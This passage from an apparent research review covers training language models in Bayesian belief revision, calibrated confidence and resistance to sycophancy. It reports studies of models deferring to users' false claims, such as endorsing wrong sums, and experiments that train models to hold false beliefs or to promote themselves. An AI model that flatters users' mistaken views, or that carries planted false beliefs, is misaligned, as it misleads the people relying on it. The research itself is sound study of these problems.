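Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, covered a wider range of subjects. They had a language model invent nearly 15,000 scenarios about sport, healthcare and everyday life, such as a series of matches from which to estimate a player's strength. For each one, a language model also wrote a small program describing how the hidden facts produce the observations. Running the program gives a probability for every answer from 0 to 100. The researchers then fine-tuned small models with the loss

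−Σ pₖ log p̂ₖ

where pₖ is the program's probability for answer k and p̂ₖ is the model's. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match.

Before training, Llama 3 8B put much of its probability on certain numbers, such as multiples of ten. Afterwards, its answers were closer to the programs' answers, even for patterns of evidence absent from the training scenarios. Training on sport alone also improved its answers about healthcare. The method also improved calibration on ordinary multiple-choice tests by more than rescaling the model's probabilities could.

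### Looking for the beliefs inside the model

A model could copy the ideal reasoner's recommendations without forming anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in models from the flight study, mainly Gemma 2 9B. It compares the Bayesian-taught version with the answer-taught version, which had learned from correct answers.

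The Bayesian-taught version made the same recommendation as the ideal reasoner 84% of the time, and the answer-taught version 69%. When the Bayesian-taught version disagreed with the ideal reasoner, it usually picked the ideal reasoner's second choice rather than the third. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version.

The researchers then trained probes to read beliefs about the user's tastes from the network's activity. From the middle layers onward, the probes recovered much of what the ideal reasoner would believe in both the Bayesian-taught and answer-taught versions. They were more accurate in the Bayesian-taught version, and they recovered almost nothing in the original model.

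To test whether the models use these beliefs, the researchers averaged the activity from 500 conversations in which the user clearly had one preference, such as low prices. They blended this average into other conversations and measured how often the model changed or kept its recommendation as the ideal reasoner would. The Bayesian-taught version did so 77% of the time and the answer-taught version 52%, which is about chance.

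Next, they swapped the averaged beliefs between the two versions. The answer-taught version's score rose from 52% to 61% with the other's beliefs, while the Bayesian-taught version's score fell from 77% to 61%. If the two versions differed only in their beliefs, each should have reached the other's score. Neither did, so they probably also differ in how they turn a belief into a recommendation. This comes close to separating a belief from a habit inside a network. However, activity taken from one network may not work as well in another, which would also lower the scores.

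In another comparison, which avoids the swap, the researchers put the beliefs read by the probes into the ideal reasoner's formula for choosing a flight. For the Bayesian-taught version, the resulting choices agreed with the ideal reasoner's 86% of the time, only two points more than the model's own choices did. For the answer-taught version, they agreed 78% of the time, a gain of nine points. The Bayesian-taught version therefore seems to make nearly full use of its beliefs, with most of its remaining errors coming from the beliefs themselves.

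This conclusion holds better on average than case by case. In individual conversations, the accuracy of the belief a probe recovered did not predict how close the model's choice came to the ideal one. The model also doesn't seem to revise its beliefs one round at a time. When the researchers let information pass only from each round to the next, agreement fell from 84% to 56%, but it fell only to 68% when the model had to gather the evidence from all the rounds at once.

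### Separating truth from the user's opinion

In the flight task, the user's choices are the evidence. A user's opinion is much weaker evidence on most questions of fact, but chat models often give it too much weight. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried to correct this with synthetic examples in which a claim's truth does not depend on what the user thinks.

The researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, a user agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the researchers trained models to give the correct answer in both cases. They first removed the claims that a model got wrong when the prompt contained no opinion, because a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn that the user's opinion is irrelevant to whether the claim is true.

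The training transferred to subjects it hadn't covered. On questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, models agreed with the user 5 to 10 percentage points less often. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, although the training data contained no maths. But the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, began to endorse every false sum.

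The template's choice of user is a problem because it always describes a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, who gives an opinion on a claim "about the field of Linguistics". If the opinion is unrelated to the truth, it carries no information about the claim, and the justified push is zero. A model that applied this lesson literally would ignore experts in their own field.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that training against deference can make models ignore good evidence. The study measured two kinds of answer change separately. *Yielding* means dropping a correct answer because the user suggests another without giving evidence, while *updating* means correcting a wrong answer after reading a note with relevant facts.

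Four small chat models were trained with DPO to hold firm under pressure. On fact-checking questions, this reduced yielding in Llama-3.1-8B by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced updating by 53.7 points. Training the same model to update raised updating on maths problems by 15.0 points, but also raised yielding by 11.7 points.

A model can learn to resist pressure without becoming less willing to update its beliefs. On questions about obscure people and works, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased updating by 9.6. Training it on both kinds of example improved both behaviours on three of the four question sets. Qwen3-8B benefited much less. It yielded only 17% of the time before training, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four sets.

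Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive yielding and updating, much as Shapira and colleagues found for deference to users and to reliable sources. This may be why it is hard to change one without the other. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the note always supports the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would get a perfect score for updating. A test of good judgment would also need false notes.

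*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar mixed approach, in which some training examples reward a model for rejecting false persuasion and others reward it for accepting correct persuasion. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a bare "are you sure?" can lead a model to correct its own mistakes if it has room to reason before answering again. Steering a model's internal activity away from sycophancy can also suppress this self-correction.

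All these training methods need someone to supply the correct answers. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, also use them, but reward each step of the model's reasoning according to how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, do without correct answers altogether. They sample a group of replies to one question, and each reply must also predict how the group will answer. A reply then earns

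log (share of the group that gave this answer / share the group predicted)

plus a score for the accuracy of its prediction. Suppose a user insists that a statement is true, and the group predicts that 60% of its members will agree, but only 40% do. Those who disagree earn log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and those who agree earn −0.41. Answers that are more common than expected do well, whereas everyone can see from the prompt that some replies will side with the user.

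The training reduced the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The method of Wei and colleagues does about as well on the same questions with far less computation. The reward favours the model's own view, so the training can't correct a misconception that most of the replies share. A model that ignored users would also rarely change its answer, so these figures don't show whether the trained model still accepts good corrections.

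The strongest current models may need more help accepting corrections than resisting pressure. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gives models a student's correct solutions to engineering problems about trusses, along with the student's claim that the solutions are wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. Another commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected correct solutions to about a quarter of the problems it had solved itself.

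### Training stated confidence

Doubt is useful only if it varies with the question, but training a model to doubt can make it hedge about everything. Wu and colleagues' "incapable" models, for example, chose "I don't know" more often even on questions they could answer.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that reflects how often it is right. Before training, this small chat model gave near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers. Cacioli asked it 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, converted the number of correct answers to each question into a confidence target from 5% to 95%, and fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by that target. Before evaluating any model, Cacioli publicly registered the procedure and the results that would count as failure.

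The training failed. The model's stated confidence was higher for the right answer in 55.4% of pairs of right and wrong answers before training and 50.9% afterwards, where chance is 50%. The plan had excluded every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. This also removed the questions with low confidence targets. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model learned to give that number.

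Cacioli then added the excluded questions, which was not in the registered plan, and the figure rose to 77.4%. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 50.1%, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. But the model trained on unshuffled targets had learned only two levels of confidence. Its stated confidence was 95% for about half its answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for the rest, of which 22.3% were right. By the earlier formula, its calibration error was about 18 percentage points. A constant 95% would have given an error of about 45 points, because the model now answered only 49.7% of the questions correctly, down from 57.2%.

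The false answers in the added examples probably didn't cause this loss of accuracy, since the first version excluded them and lost just as much. The crude confidence levels are easier to explain. On 85% of the training questions, the model had been right either every time or never, so there were few examples of moderate confidence to learn from.

Cacioli also mentions ConfTuner, a 2025 method that trains confidence with a form of the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For answers that are right 77.1% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying 95% and 0.18 for saying 77%, so the training encourages the model to use intermediate confidence levels.

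The improvement transferred only to a limited extent to other subjects. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many fields, the share of pairs in which the model had higher confidence in the right answer rose from 53.5% to 61.6%. Accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, a suspiciously large gain from training on confidence about trivia. The model had changed the format of its replies, and Cacioli suggests that the shorter format may have made it easier for the model to use what it had already learned. The shuffled control gave a readable answer to only 66 of the 498 questions, so it can't test this explanation. The evidence for the improvement comes from one small model and one training run.

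### Mid-training and later fine-tuning

Researchers who trained models in belief revision, resistance to pressure and stated confidence did not test whether the effects lasted through further general training. Developers often add more training, and later stages can change how a model responds to pressure, as they did in the checkpoint studies. An epistemic habit might last longer if a model learned it earlier in training.

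The best recent evidence on this is about behavior. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught base models to handle harmful requests before any post-training. For each of many harmful and ordinary prompts, the base model wrote a structured document about the goal, relevant facts and likely consequences, followed by reasoning and an answer. A judge model filtered the results, and the researchers continued next-token training on about 200 million tokens of the remaining text.

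In Qwen3-8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 25.4% to 4.9%. Most of this gain remained after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on general data with no safety examples. Models that had learned safety only in post-training did worse after the same fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues attribute the persistence to the shared structure, which connects safety to the reasoning the models use on other tasks. Belief revision might benefit in the same way, but a model can refuse harmful requests without being good at weighing evidence.

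Nutter and colleagues studied the effect of timing when training a model to hold false beliefs or show odd behaviours such as self-promotion. As in their test with Harry Potter, they compared training the chat model directly with adding weight changes learned on the base model, which imitates mid-training without repeating the post-training. They also measured how decisively each model preferred some things to others, because fine-tuning often makes a model's preferences erratic. Llama-3.3-70B scored 84.8 before either intervention, 73.3 with the added weight changes and 41.6 after direct training.

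Adding the weights is the gentler method, but it could also be less effective. On average, the trained behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B scored 42.5 with the added weights and 74.6 with direct training, compared with 27.2 in the original model. In OLMo-3, the benefits for coherence held whether the researchers added the weights after supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning. These results don't show that an epistemic habit would transfer, but they make the question easy to test. Researchers could train the base version of OLMo-3 on the flight conversations and add the resulting weight change to each later checkpoint.

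### Choosing the norms

Whoever creates the training data has to choose what counts as good reasoning. Bayes' rule determines how to combine a prior belief with evidence, but it doesn't supply the prior or the weight of the evidence. Qiu and colleagues gave all 624 sets of preferences the same prior probability. This suited their simulated users, whose preferences were spread evenly across the sets, but real people tend to like cheap flights. With real users, the untrained models started well, probably because their predictions already leaned toward cheap flights.

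Zhang and colleagues left many of these decisions to the language model that wrote their programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the programs' answers less closely than even an untrained Llama 3 8B. Gemini may be poor at this kind of inference, or may have made different but sensible assumptions about the athletes. The trained models also came closer to human judgments, which gives the programs some independent support, although human judgments have biases too.

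Other methods use the model's own answers as the standard. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to answer as it would if the user had expressed no opinion. The current model generates these target answers, because answers from an older model would also pass on that model's weaker abilities and outdated standards. Betz and Richardson made small models more coherent by training them on text the models had written. These methods need no outside source of correct answers, but they preserve any mistake the model makes consistently.

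In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) hold that a user's certainty is merely social pressure when it comes without new content. This norm can be disputed, because if confident people are right more often than hesitant ones, their confidence is evidence for what they say. Bhalla and Gligorić tested prompts rather than training, but they saw similar side effects. Telling models not to be sycophantic made some more sycophantic. Asking them to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked much better, but it strengthened Claude Haiku 4.5's existing tendency to contradict confident users.

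How much weight a developer teaches a model to give each source matters more when the sources are newspapers, government agencies or religious leaders, because the developer is deciding for everyone who uses the model. When events eventually settle a question, as with forecasts, developers can avoid much of this weighting by scoring the model's probabilities against what happened, but many moral and religious disputes have no outcome to score against.

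Developers can at least make their choices visible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recommends auditing preference data and the rubrics that automated judges apply. Wei and colleagues published their template, so anyone can see that it gives no weight to a linguist's opinion about language.
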